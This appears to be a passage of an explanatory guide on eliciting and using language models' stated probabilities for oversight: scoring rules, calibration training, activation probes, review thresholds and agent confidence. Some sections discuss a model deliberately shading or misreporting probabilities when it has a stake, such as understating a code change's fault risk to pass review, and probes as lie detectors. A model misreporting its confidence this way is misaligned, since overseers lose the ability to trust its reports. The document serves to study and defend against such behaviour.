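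For each case, Yamin and colleagues first asked the model for the probability alone five times and averaged the replies. They then added costs in new calls, with thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and described the decision in eight ways, including as insurance, a trade and a bet. The model had to state its probability again and choose an action.

This design separates two kinds of failure. A model may change its stated probability when only the costs have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability in the same reply. Adding the costs moved the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain. Between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated, and larger models did hardly any better.

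A model may contradict itself because it got the arithmetic wrong, so a contradiction doesn't show that it has a different, hidden belief. When Yamin and colleagues had the models reason step by step through the payoffs, three of the larger ones contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions, while the smaller models still did so in 15% or more. To tell an arithmetic error from a hidden belief, an overseer can give the model a probability, such as 0.30, and ask it to choose. If the model still chooses wrongly, it can't apply the payoffs, so its other choices are poor evidence of what it believes.

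A model's choices across different thresholds are more informative than any single choice. A model that acts at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.833 behaves as if its probability were between the two. If it acts at 0.833 but not at 0.5, no single probability explains both decisions.

The models also usually failed to identify when information needed for a decision was missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the cases. When asked for a short answer, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of all cases.

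Yamin and colleagues reduced these failures by fine-tuning each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that follows from it. Models trained to give short answers moved their probabilities by only 0.02 to 0.12 once costs appeared. The decision rule transferred well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff, where the short-answer models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions.

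The experiments cover only small models. Based on earlier studies, Yamin and colleagues describe leading models as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. Until an overseer has tested a model, it is safer to ask it for the probability in a prompt that doesn't mention the costs, and then apply the threshold in ordinary software.

The training used each model's own probabilities as its targets rather than the true outcomes, so it could make decisions consistent with those probabilities without making the probabilities more accurate. A model would pass the test if it overstated every student's risk of dropping out and intervened accordingly, or if it deliberately stated a false probability and then chose as if it were true.

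## Whether the model has reason to report what it expects

A strictly proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best report, but only for a forecaster who gains from a good score. A weather forecaster whose job depends on the Brier score has a reason to be honest. A language model gains nothing when an overseer scores its answers afterwards, because the score doesn't change the model. Its reporting habits come from training, where each reward or loss adjusts its parameters to make some kinds of response more likely. An overseer therefore needs to ask what the training rewarded.

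### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a chance $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank, however small $q$ is. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

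Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed popular benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found that the vast majority give credit only for correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Benchmark scores affect training indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data and methods. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers applies the same grading during training.

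A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ and passing scores 0, answering earns $q - L(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 2 gives the two-thirds threshold from the audit of Qwen2.5 models. Answering with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, and answering with a 70% chance gains 0.1. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 move the threshold to 50%, 75% and 90%.

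### A scoring rule in the prompt

An overseer can write such a rule into the prompt, but this only helps if the model can already judge its chances of being right and apply the rule. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt stated how much credit the model would earn for declining to answer, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

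The models passed more often as the penalty rose, so the instruction had some effect. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four had negative scores and would have done better by passing every time. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9. The scores don't show whether the models misjudged their chances or misapplied the rule.

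In one simple procedure, the model answered twice, compared the two answers and passed if they were inconsistent. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, this raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. When it did not, the procedure reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

### How preference training can reward confident wording

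Training on human preferences can distort reports in another way. Suppose a rater who can't check the date compares "The service launched in 1998" with "Probably 1998, but I'm not sure". If raters tend to choose the first version, training will reward confident wording whether or not the date is right, and the model will learn to use it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence.

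Preference training may also make a model underconfident. Raters who punish confident mistakes would teach it to hedge, and Alur and colleagues suspected that preference training made forecasts too cautious. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper also cites work in which preference training reduced errors such as common misconceptions. An overseer therefore can't tell which way to correct a model's probabilities just from knowing that its developer used human preferences.

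### Training on a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their model reasons, answers and states a probability $p$, and the reward is correctness minus the squared error of that probability:

$$R = o - (p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any given answer, the best report is its true chance $q$ of being right, because the squared error is strictly proper. With that report, the expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

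Giving the exam at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and averaging the scores produces the same reward. Suppose a right answer earns $2(1-t)$, a wrong one loses $2t$, and the model answers whenever its stated probability $p$ is above $t$. On average, a right answer then earns $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one loses $p^2$, as in the formula for $R$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that under other non-negative weightings of the thresholds, the model also never does worse by reporting honestly or giving a better answer.

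Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | Right, trained task | Brier | ECE | Right, new tasks | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
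| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than training it on the scoring rule. The trained model had an ECE of only 0.09 on the original task even when prompted to skip the analysis.

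The model trained for correctness alone had a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. If it had stated its overall success rate every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.23. Most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore came from better calibration, although AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On new tasks, the ECE was 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large.

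Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the same reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's mistakes with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude from the model's activations that training mainly sharpened information about correctness that the model already had.

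They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59%.

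*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score to train the probability a model states for an answer it has already given. *ConfTuner* avoids reinforcement learning and minimizes a tokenized Brier loss,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(\frac{i}{100} - o\right)^2$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability the model assigns to writing the number $i$. The loss is lowest on average when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

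*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.048 on trivia and from 0.542 to 0.125 on three other sets, where AUROC also rose from 0.715 to 0.815. But the loss trains only the final confidence number. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training.

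### Rewards that make a model give up

A reward for calibration alone gives a model reason to answer wrongly on purpose when it is unsure of the right answer. If the model honestly reports the probability $q$ that its answer is correct, its expected squared error is $q(1-q)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. The model can therefore earn a perfect score by answering "Unknown" and stating 0%, while an honest 90% answer has an expected squared error of 0.09.

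Including correctness in the reward prevents this only if correctness has enough weight. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest report is $q(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative when $q$ is below 50%, so giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying. With a logarithmic score of equal weight to correctness, the threshold is about 65%.

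Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards on questions from which they had randomly removed two source passages. The table shows the share of questions the model got right.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
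| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared error reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. ECE and the Brier score can't reveal this loss of accuracy, because an "Unknown" with a stated probability of 0% counts as a perfect forecast. An overseer also has to check accuracy and the share of refusals.

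### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before this training, three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. A model that almost never writes 30% has almost no opportunity to learn when 30% would be right.

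Qwen3-8B still gave mostly high probabilities after training on Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average stated probability was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage that first teaches the model to use the whole scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response's target is halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20, so the average target is still 0.40. Training uses equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns low confidence from its wrong responses but learns to copy the reasoning only from the right ones.

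The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics problems. The other tasks are eight sets of general questions.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
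| The same after CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 | 0.251 |
| The same after CalibSFT | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 | 0.224 |

CalibSFT also improved the average ECE, AUROC and Brier score of the study's three other reinforcement learning methods without lowering their average accuracy. Used alone, it made the ranking worse on the other tasks. Even the combined methods have only slightly better Brier scores on those tasks than always stating 50%, which scores 0.25. An overseer should therefore test a model on the work in question even if its developer trained it with a proper scoring rule.

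### What survives if a model shades its reports

A model shades a report when it states a probability different from the one its information supports. Pressure in the prompt could cause this. Suppose a user writes that a code change has to go live today, then asks for the chance of a fault. If training rewarded responses that users liked, the model may state a lower risk than it would have if the user hadn't mentioned the deadline. A model might also misreport deliberately, giving a false number to influence what the overseer does.

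Stated probabilities depend most on the model's cooperation, because the overseer has only the number the model writes. P(True) and digit weighting have the same weakness, since they use token probabilities from a reply about confidence.

The token probabilities of an ordinary answer can measure a model's confidence without the model having to describe it, but only if the model is trying to answer correctly. If it has learned to give a convenient answer instead, that answer can have a probability close to 1. Agreement between sampled answers has the same limitation, because a habit that affects every call will produce agreement on the convenient answer.

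Recalibration can correct a model that shades its probabilities in a consistent way, such as stating 5% whenever the risk is 15%. It doesn't work if the amount of shading depends on who is asking or what the answer will decide, unless the overseer has outcome data from each situation.

To test whether a user's remarks pressure the model, an overseer can ask the same question in fresh calls with and without them. If the reported probability changes when the remarks contain no evidence, the model is responding to the pressure. A constant answer is less informative, because a model could distort both answers equally and still pass coherence checks and reference bets.

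### Probes that read more than the model states

A probe uses the model's activations instead of the number that the model writes. Xi and colleagues trained one on about 10,000 answers to trivia questions, using activations from after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote the answer. They applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The table gives Murphy's decomposition for Qwen3-14B.

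| Questions | Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| EntityQuestions | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| NQ-open | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
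| SimpleQA | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| SimpleQA | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The terms don't add up exactly because the stated numbers vary within groups. Uncertainty differs slightly between the two methods because some responses had no readable number.

On the first three sets, the probe had roughly two to three times the resolution of the stated probability. Recalibration alone could not have produced that gain, so the activations contained information about correctness that was not reflected in the stated probability. But on SimpleQA, where the model was right only about 7% of the time, the probe's Brier score was low yet slightly worse than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

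The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, when the model chose the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. On mathematics problems, the trivia probe's ranking still worked, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

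Xi and colleagues also trained models to state the probe's number, so that people without access to the activations could use it. This reduced Qwen3-14B's average ECE on the three other sets from 0.542 to 0.113, or to 0.099 when all answers to a question shared one target. However, an overseer who uses the stated number is again relying on the model's written report.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to forecast news events. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability, but their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because recalibrating the stated probabilities might have produced the same improvement. On questions from two new sources, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064 and 0.140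 but stayed below the stated probability's 0.089 and 0.178.

The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. The probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher than that of the model's stated probability, even among responses whose reasoning had not already revealed a probability. On competition mathematics, a probe ranked the answers of a calibration-trained Qwen3-8B better than recalibrated stated probabilities did, but its ECE was slightly worse (0.143 against 0.125).

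Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors. They removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time and found 460 cases in which its stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

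This shows that a probe can detect an influence that doesn't appear in the reasoning. It doesn't show that a probe can detect a false probability, because the stated number had also moved and the overseer could already see it. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article instead, the model changed its forecast and cited the article on 81% of questions. In such cases the model's estimate may have changed, which would leave no better estimate inside the model for a probe to recover.

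If a probe is trained only on answers to ordinary questions, nobody knows whether it will work when a model misreports. A gap between the probe's estimate and the probability the model states doesn't prove misreporting, because ordinary overconfidence also produces large gaps.

### Questions where the model has a stake

A model has a stake in a question if the answer affects something its training has rewarded. The model needn't have feelings or conscious aims. For example, training may have rewarded a coding model when reviewers accepted its work, and an overseer may then ask it how likely its change is to contain a fault.

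A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest report when another reward depends on the number. Suppose the true risk is $q$, the model reports $p$, and each unit of reported risk costs it an extra $b$. Training would minimize

$$(p-q)^2 + bp$$

and the best report is $q - b/2$. With $b = 0.2$, a model should report a 15% risk as 5%. A fixed limit can distort reports even more easily. If the overseer accepts only changes with a stated risk of 10% or less, reporting 10% instead of 15% adds just 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. Any larger reward for acceptance makes the false report worthwhile.

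Good calibration on ordinary questions can't rule out that a model shades its probabilities when it has a stake. Such a model would answer trivia questions the same way as one that always reports honestly, so the results give no reason to prefer either explanation. They do show that the model can produce calibrated probabilities in that setting, which is useful but doesn't establish that it will do so elsewhere.

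Including a few high-stakes cases in a large test doesn't help much if the overseer looks only at the overall score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are high-stakes, and on those the model states a 5% risk when the true rate is 40%. If it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the 20 questions add at most 0.007 to its expected calibration error. The overseer has to score high-stakes questions separately, and needs many more than 20 for a precise estimate.

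The best seed questions are past cases from the same situation. For the coding model, these would be changes it wrote itself under the same review rules. The overseer can also ask a model that didn't write the change, but that model needs the same test, because similar training may have taught it similar habits. For rare events, such as a model hiding a serious fault, there may be too few known outcomes to test any of these probabilities.

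## Using a probability to accept an answer or send it for review

Once a model's probabilities have proved reliable on past cases, an overseer still has to use them to make decisions. The simplest is whether to accept an answer or pay someone to check it, which depends on how much a check costs and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a review costs $C$ and catches every error, and an accepted error costs $L$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. That is cheaper than a review when

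$$p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a review costs 8 and an accepted error costs 100, the threshold for accepting an answer is a 0.92 probability that it is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of setting the threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer at a fixed cost.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Forecaster B from the earlier example gave 50 answers a probability of 0.95, which is above the threshold, but only 90% of them were right. Accepting these answers costs an average of 10 each, while reviewing them would cost 8 each.

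After relabelling, both of B's groups are below 0.92, so the overseer should review all 100 answers, just as with forecaster A. B's extra resolution therefore saves nothing at these costs. If an accepted error cost 50 instead, the threshold would be 0.84, and accepting the better group would save 3 per answer. Resolution saves money only if it puts some answers above the threshold and others below it.

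Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share $d$ of them, a review prevents an expected loss of $d(1-p)L$, and the threshold becomes $1 - C/(dL)$. The threshold falls to 0.90 if reviewers catch 80% of errors and to 0.84 if they catch half. If they catch less than 8%, a review costs more than the loss it prevents, whatever the value of $p$.

The catch rate can also differ between kinds of answer, so the most doubtful answers aren't always the best ones to review. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic errors but only 10% of errors in obscure citations. Reviewing a calculation with a 0.85 chance of being right reduces the expected loss by 13.5, while reviewing an obscure citation with a 0.60 chance reduces it by only 4, which is less than the review costs. For this reason, the learning-to-defer methods that Lin and colleagues describe include the reviewer's error rate in the decision.

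If reviewers are scarce, the overseer should start with the answers where a review prevents the most loss. When all errors cause the same loss and are equally easy to catch, these are the answers least likely to be correct. When losses differ, an answer with a 2% chance of an error that loses 10,000 should come before one with a 40% chance of an error that loses 100. But if the model understated the 2% as 0.2%, the overseer would review them in the wrong order.

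### Accuracy-coverage curves

An accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy of the accepted answers at each possible threshold, plotted against coverage, the share of answers accepted. To draw it, the analyst sorts past answers from the highest score to the lowest and accepts them one at a time, calculating accuracy and coverage at each step. Many papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy and report the area under that curve (AURC), where lower is better. Like AUROC, AURC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their values.

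An overseer with an accuracy target can read the coverage off the curve, but an accuracy target of 92% isn't the same as a probability threshold of 0.92. Suppose 60 answers are right 98% of the time and another 40 are right 85% of the time. Accepting all 100 gives an accuracy of 92.8%, which meets the target. But the cost rule applies to each group of answers, not to the average. Accepting one of the 40 weaker answers has an expected cost of 15, while reviewing it costs 8, so the overseer should still review all 40.

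A score with few distinct values gives the overseer few choices. B's two levels allow only three policies: accept nothing, accept half the answers at 90% accuracy, or accept everything at 70%. No threshold reaches 95% accuracy, and accepting only a random part of the better group would lower coverage without raising accuracy. The stated probabilities in Alves and Vermeersch's automation study failed for the same reason.

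### Guarantees from a limited test

A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on past cases may do worse on new ones, partly because the overseer chose it for doing well on those cases. Conformal prediction and risk control account for the possibility that it did well by chance.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. To reach a rate of 90% on multiple-choice questions, an analyst could take 99 questions with known answers, record the probability the model gave each right option, and use the tenth lowest as a cutoff. The set for a new question contains every option whose probability is at or above the cutoff. If the new question resembles the old ones, the probability of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The set excludes that option only if it ranks in the lowest ten, so the set contains it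 at least 90% of the time.

If a method produces sets of options that contain the correct answer 90% of the time, an overseer might accept an answer when its set contains only one option. KnowNo, a robot system, similarly asks for help when its set of plausible plans is too large. But the 90% is an average over all questions, and the accepted answers can be less accurate. If 50 of 100 sets contain one option, and all ten sets that miss the correct answer are among those 50, only 80% of the accepted answers are correct.

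Risk control directly limits the error rate among accepted answers. Before looking at the outcomes, the overseer lists possible thresholds from strict to lenient. The overseer then goes through them in order, calculating the highest error rate that is still plausible given the test results, and stops at the first threshold where that rate exceeds the limit. The overseer uses the last threshold that passed. An overseer who tried twenty thresholds in no fixed order and kept the most lenient one that passed would be much more likely to choose, by chance, one whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

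Both methods assume that scores and outcomes in future cases follow the same joint distribution as in the test cases. This assumption fails if the model version or the kind of work changes, or if the model misreports only when the stakes are high.

### Rare and severe errors

To support a claim of 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, an overseer needs to check at least 299 accepted answers and find no errors. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. If the overseer finds one error, the same claim requires 473 answers.

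| Accuracy to support | Accepted cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Good systems often fail such a test. A model that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of answering 299 cases without an error.

The evidence needed to skip review grows quickly with the severity of a possible error. If a review costs 8 and an error costs 100,000, the threshold is 0.99992, and supporting it takes about 37,400 accepted cases without an error. An overseer with a few hundred cases can't justify skipping the review, whatever probability the model gives. It may be better to reduce the damage, for example by making the action reversible or by withholding permission for it, which Lin and colleagues call capability gating. They suggest that gating may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate.

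### A score based on decisions

An overseer who knows the costs can calculate what each elicitation method would have cost on past cases. When the costs are unknown, methods can be compared by the Behavioral Alignment Score, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose in *BAS* and which averages the overseer's payoff over all thresholds. At threshold $t$, the overseer accepts an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. Accepting a right answer earns 1, accepting a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and declining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.92 the loss is 11.5, which matches the ratio of the costs above, where accepting a wrong answer costs 92 more than reviewing it and accepting a right one saves a review costing 8.

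Averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a right answer a score of $s$ and a wrong one

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is $s + (1-q)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = q$. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99, and the score falls without limit as confidence approaches 1. In the earlier example, A scores 0.34, B scores 0.39 and B relabelled scores 0.41, the same ranking as by Brier score.

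Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are old by late 2026. All twelve scored below zero on SimpleQA's factual questions, so declining every question would have been better than relying on their stated confidence. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence near 1.

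Isotonic recalibration raised GPT-4o-mini's score on SimpleQA from −3.86 to 0.001. Declining every question would have scored 0, so after recalibration the model's answers were no longer harmful, but they were barely more useful than not answering. In practice, BAS correlated strongly with the logarithmic score, and it is just as sensitive to wrong answers given with nearly 100% confidence.

### Agents and compounding errors

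An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code. A question about its confidence could refer to the next action, the whole task, or the chance of irreversible damage, so the overseer has to specify which. Even a percentage for the whole task can be ambiguous. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their score on hidden tests, so an estimate of 80% is a predicted score, not an 80% chance that the program works.

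If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success, the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds only 61% of the time. Steps usually aren't independent. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if their correlation is 0.5. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without an error 62% of the time.

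Multiplying the confidence an agent states at each step can also overstate the chance that the whole task succeeds, because overconfidence compounds. On chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. Conformal guarantees also weaken as the number of steps grows. If a method allows a 1% error rate at each step, the only general guarantee for 20 steps is an error rate of at most 20%. The overseer should therefore ask the agent for its confidence in the whole task and score that confidence against the final outcome.

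### When to ask an agent

Asking the model for a probability before it starts work helps the overseer decide whether to delegate the task at all. Asking again before an irreversible action matters more than asking at regular intervals, because the same chance of error can call for different responses depending on how much harm the error would do. If the chance of error is 10% and a review costs 8, opening a file that might be the wrong one needs no review, but sending an email needs one when sending it to the wrong person would cost 1,000.

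A warning can also come too late. In the ALFWorld runs with errors, the Qwen agent made its first error about a third of the way through, while stating an average confidence of 0.86 in that action. It later got back to where it had been before the error in 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded, because the agent had used up too many of its steps.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before, during and after 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh agent built on the same model made each estimate and could read the code but not run it. After the work, the agent either judged directly whether the change was correct or looked for bugs before judging.

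| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before seeing the finished work than after, perhaps because a plausible change can raise the estimate even when it is wrong. With 100 tasks, chance could explain the differences. During the work, Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

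Looking for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but roughly doubled the cost. The search lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount, while Platt scaling GPT's ordinary estimates cut the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered estimates more on failed tasks, which recalibration can't do, though again the differences could be due to chance.

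### Newer agents and better estimates

Newer models still have this problem. In *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a run that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

Lin and colleagues found that agents' forecasts of success became more overconfident as runs went on. When answering questions with a search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro overstated its chances by 25 points early in a run and by 61 points late in one, though the late figure is based on only 13 estimates. On ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's own forecasts did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 and the forecasts had 0.533. Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so higher confidence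 was a sign of failure. Any confidence signal for an agent should have to predict failure better than the step count does, and the overseer should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the estimate by splitting it into parts. A model breaks "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone", and finds evidence for each in the record of the run. It then estimates each claim's probability in a separate call and multiplies the results. The table gives the BAS when Qwen-3.8 27B judged runs by three agents, including GPT-5.5. The last column gives the score from always stating the agents' average success rate, calculated from the published rates.

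| Benchmark | Success rate | Direct question | Separate claims | Always the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SkillsBench | 49% | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The method clearly beats asking the model directly for a probability, but it does no better than assigning every answer the overall success rate. It is therefore most useful to an overseer who has no past outcomes from which to estimate that rate. A reviewer can also use the separate claims to see where to look.

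Training can add resolution. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent's confidence at each step according to whether the whole task succeeded. On recorded runs, the AUROC of that confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Overseers with access to a model's internals can also use an agent's activations, which *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports are a far more reliable signal than its text.

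### How people read a confidence display

If the overseer shows the probability to a human reviewer, its effect depends on how the reviewer understands it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

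Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some saw no indicator, and others saw sources, a confidence label, a percentage or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Each confidence display had a high or low version, such as 85% or 30%. On average, people rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 when they saw a high version and 3.62 when they saw a low one. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but percentages got the lowest trust ratings in the experiment.

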